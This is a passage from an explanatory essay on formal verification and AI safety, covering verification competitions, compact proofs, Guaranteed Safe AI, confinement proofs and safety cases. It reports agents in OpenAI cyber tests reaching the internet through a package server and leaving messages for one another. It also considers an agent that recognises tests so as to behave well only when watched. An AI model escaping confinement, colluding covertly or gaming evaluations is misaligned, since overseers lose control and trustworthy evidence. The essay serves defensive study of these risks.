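The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The networks most like today's language models were image-classifying transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers had cut them down to two or three layers to make them easier to verify. The transformers labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

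The properties are also modest. Most concern *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the output. For VGGNet16, these changes ranged from altering a single pixel to slightly altering all 150,528 colour values of an image. Such a proof applies only to one image and close variants of it, and it doesn't show that the label is right.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results on small photographs in ten categories, which ordinary networks label correctly well over 90% of the time. One network trained for verification was right about 84% of the time, and a tool could prove that 66% of the test pictures would keep their correct label if no colour value changed by more than 2/255. With a limit four times as large, a similar network was right 57% of the time, and there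 were proofs for 35% of the pictures.

One set of problems comes from chatbots, which may have to admit that they aren't human when someone asks. A small network has to recognise that question however the user words it. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers generated variants of a question, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and used the tools to try to prove that the small network recognises every point in the box. A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but a wording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the points.

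### Trusting the tools

A verification tool can have bugs, like any program. The competition deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one, yet the tool in fourth place had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. When a tool reports that a network breaks a property, it has to supply an input that anyone can check by running the network on it. There is no such input when a tool reports that a property holds, so the organisers hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check.

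This matters more now that AI systems write such tools. Two researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, which is good test evidence, but a mistake would go unnoticed if no other tool found a counterexample.

Many of the tools also calculate as if the network used exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Bentley made the same kind of assumption about integers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their own check of counterexamples depends on rounding when an output is very close to the limit, and that using a fixed software version makes the result repeatable but not exact.

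*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies similar methods to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to check whether its choice of next word survives tiny changes to the numbers that represent a text. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, 150 checks found no wrong certificates, but the share of cases certified at one size of change fell from 54% to 40%. Choosing a factor because it passed 150 checks makes the result partly a test rather than a proof. Even if the checks were independent, by the rule of three they would still allow about 2% of certificates to be wrong.

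### Compact proofs

A proof of local robustness establishes little about how a model behaves across all its inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for proofs about overall accuracy. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Researchers who know the algorithm may be able to prove something about the network without trying every input.

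Their model was a one-layer transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. It has 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. The weights show that the model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number smaller by 1, and then copies the number with the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

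A proof can use this. If order hardly matters, it can deal with many orderings at once, and it only has to consider sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of the model and compared many ways of doing the proof. These are averages:

| How the proof works | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
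| Treats the model's parts separately and ignores order | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement in the bounds | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is a success because it needs about four million times less computation than trying everything and gives up less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose much more because the explanation isn't exact. The weights also contain small irregularities that nobody can explain, and a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them. Suppose a calculation has 100 errors of 0.1 each. If their signs are random, the errors typically add up to about 1, but a proof that doesn't include information about the signs must allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up as the main obstacle, and errors have more chances to accumulate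 in a model with more layers.

Later work has used compact proofs partly to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites follow-up studies by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, points out that a more faithful explanation of a network leads to a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof, so interpretability researchers can score their explanations objectively. This use of proofs is still some way from a safety guarantee for a large model, and at least one advocate of formal methods regards the 2024 result as roughly negative because the proofs were already demanding for a toy model doing a toy task.

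### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general scheme with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

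The car that switched to a simple braking controller fits this description. Its world model was a set of figures for speed and braking, its specification was that the car must not hit the obstacle, and the proof showed that the monitor would always switch in time. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of argument to much more complicated settings, and they would accept a limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee.

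A year earlier, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a stronger claim in a paper whose title calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). They imagined machines with proven limits: computers that nobody could log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that couldn't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that would work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Both men also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so the two proposals are easy to confuse, but someone can think the 2024 scheme is worth pursuing without believing it is the only way to control AI.

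### Can anyone write the specification and the world model?

Critics doubt that anyone can specify harm. Misinformation is a hard case because a genuine photograph in the wrong context can mislead some viewers and not others. A specification of good behaviour in general would probably have gaps, and a capable AI trying to satisfy it could find them. Defenders reply that a useful specification can be much narrower. "Nobody logs in without the right credentials" is precise and worth proving, even though it doesn't define harm. Narrow specifications answer the objection for risks that come down to a few recognisable events, but not for misinformation. The proposals would need a specification for risks like misinformation too if they were to make advanced AI safe in general.

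The objection to the world model is stronger. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that checking whether DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for property-based testing, doesn't object to formal verification as such. Other critics point to a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a harmful virus may take years to have its full effect.

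Defenders answer that critics are attacking a proposal nobody needs to make. A synthesiser can refuse known pathogens by comparing sequences with a list, without simulating a body. Defenders also complain that critics take the most extreme version of each idea and treat separate proposals as one. This is partly fair, but Dalrymple and colleagues do discuss keeping the risk from a given DNA sequence below a set limit, which would mean predicting what an unfamiliar sequence can do. Checking against a list is practical but misses new pathogens, and the biology needed to predict their effects doesn't exist.

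A world model can be inexact if engineers assume the worst wherever they are unsure, as they did when they allowed for the car speeding up between checks. The result is sound if nothing worse than they assumed can happen, but the uncertainty causes false alarms. A car approaching a wall might stop a few metres earlier than it needs to, which is a minor loss. For an AI that gives advice to millions of people, assuming the worst about every reader would rule out nearly all advice.

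Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the scheme only shifts the problem to convincing people that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what might go wrong. The two tasks are hard to separate, because a list of what might go wrong is a large part of a world model. Writing the list down as a model at least lets others see what it leaves out.

### How much of the system a proof covers

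Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for formal tools, and nothing in the 2026 competition contradicts him. Defenders of the 2024 scheme can reply that it doesn't require a proof about the whole network. A checker could examine each plan or program the AI produces and pass only those with a valid proof.

A proof about software also leaves out most of what can go wrong with a machine. Engineers used formal methods to prove that the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Even if a company publishes a proof about its online AI service, users also can't tell whether the system answering them is the one in the proof.

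The British research agency ARIA has made the largest public investment in these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme started with £59 million and Dalrymple as director. The plan was to build tools for writing world models and specifications, train AI systems to use them, and try the results in areas such as energy networks. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a new organisation for the training because general-purpose models were improving quickly. It concentrated on the tools instead. The programme doesn't seem to have produced a guarantee for any advanced AI system in real use.

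### Proofs about the code that AI writes

A program written by an AI is much easier to verify than the AI itself. The proof is about the program's code, so the model's size and goals don't matter.

The effort such proofs require has changed quickly. In 2025 a researcher at the software company Galois had Claude Code turn one of his old papers into formal mathematics in Lean. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent got through about half the plan, but probably took longer than he would have by hand. Its worst mistakes were misunderstandings that caused no error message. The agent wrote them into its comments and relied on them later, and only an expert could spot them. A year later, Claude wrote the proofs for Anthropic's project with Theorem.

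Cheaper proofs make it reasonable to verify software that nobody would have paid to verify before, but they don't make it easier to know whether the theorem is the right one. In the Galois project, more than 60% of the Lean code consisted of definitions, which Lean can't check against the author's intentions. The researcher trusted the theorems but thought he could be certain of the whole only after a laborious audit of the definitions. If machines write proofs faster than people can read definitions, the reading will limit how fast software can be verified.

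Some advocates want to go further and let an AI affect the world only through programs that it can prove correct. As in proof-carrying code, the AI would supply each program with its proof, and people would write the specifications. This would work best for functions that take data and return a result, such as sorting or encryption routines. Specifying what a program should do is much harder when it sends emails or changes a shared database, and people want AI agents to do a lot of that kind of work.

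Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software can replace more general AI. Explicit programs are worse than trained networks at many tasks, which is why people train networks. Offering AI only as a tool that answers questions doesn't help much either, because a user can turn the tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best next action, has a robot carry that action out, and repeats.

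### Proofs about confinement

A proof about the software around an AI holds whichever model runs inside, as long as the trusted base is sound. A proof about Anderson's reference monitor has the same advantage.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows both how much this could help and what its limits are. A proof that the package server, Artifactory, enforced its access rules might have exposed or ruled out the flaws that let OpenAI's agents reach the internet. But the agents were supposed to use Artifactory, so the theorem "each agent can communicate only with Artifactory" could have been true even while they left messages for one another there.

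The specification would have had to require that nothing one agent receives depends on what another agent does in order to exclude the messages. This requirement is a form of noninterference, so no monitor could check it from one agent's run alone. Engineers could enforce it more simply by giving each agent its own copy of the server and deleting the copy afterwards. They would still have to account for every other shared resource, even those not meant to carry messages, such as processor caches.

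A confined AI must also be able to send out answers, or it is useless. A proof can guarantee that answers leave only through one channel, but not that following them will help the person who reads them.

### Safety cases

No single proof, test or monitor covers all of this, so developers need a way to combine them. One way is a *safety case*, which is an assurance case (the kind of argument Rushby recommends for aircraft) whose main claim is that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers divide that claim into smaller ones until they can support each separately.

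For one set of problems in the 2026 competition, Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, because aviation authorities want evidence that trained networks behave as intended. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about them, such as whether the prediction stays stable when sensor readings change by a given amount. A proof of stability would be useful in a safety case, but it would not show that the predictions are accurate, since a network that always predicted 1,000 hours would be perfectly stable. The developers would also need tests to show accuracy, and monitoring to show that the aircraft in service resemble those in the tests.

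A safety case for an AI agent might claim that the agent won't leak a company's secret files:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data can leave only through one gateway | Proof about the software that confines the agent | Someone sets the software up wrongly, or the hardware leaks |
| The agent tries to leak files in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs | 3,000 test runs without an attempt | The agent recognises the tests, or real tasks differ from them |
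| The gateway misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts | 300 staged attempts, all blocked | Real attempts are cleverer than staged ones |
| Staff stop the agent after an alarm | Monitoring, and drills with false attempts | Staff don't understand the alarm |

If the figures in the second and third rows are right, and the gateway blocks real attempts as reliably as staged ones, the developers can multiply the figures and conclude that fewer than 1 run in 100,000 will leak anything. But an agent capable enough to attempt a leak may also choose a method that the gateway misses. In the worst case it always does, and the developers can then claim only the 1 in 1,000 from the second row. By the rule of three, each figure has 95% confidence, but the guaranteed confidence in both together is only 90%, because either could be wrong.

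The layout makes it easier to see which claims depend on the same assumption. If the agent recognises tests, it may avoid leaking files in the 3,000 runs and behave well during the drills, so the claims in the second and fourth rows could fail together. The proof in the first row would still hold, since it doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour.

The quality of a safety case depends on the people who challenge it, because the developers who write it usually want to release the product. Developers also have to keep the case up to date. A case for OpenAI's cyber tests would have rested on the claim that agents couldn't reach the internet or one another. Discovering the break-in at Artifactory should have invalidated that claim and stopped the tests until someone had re-established it.
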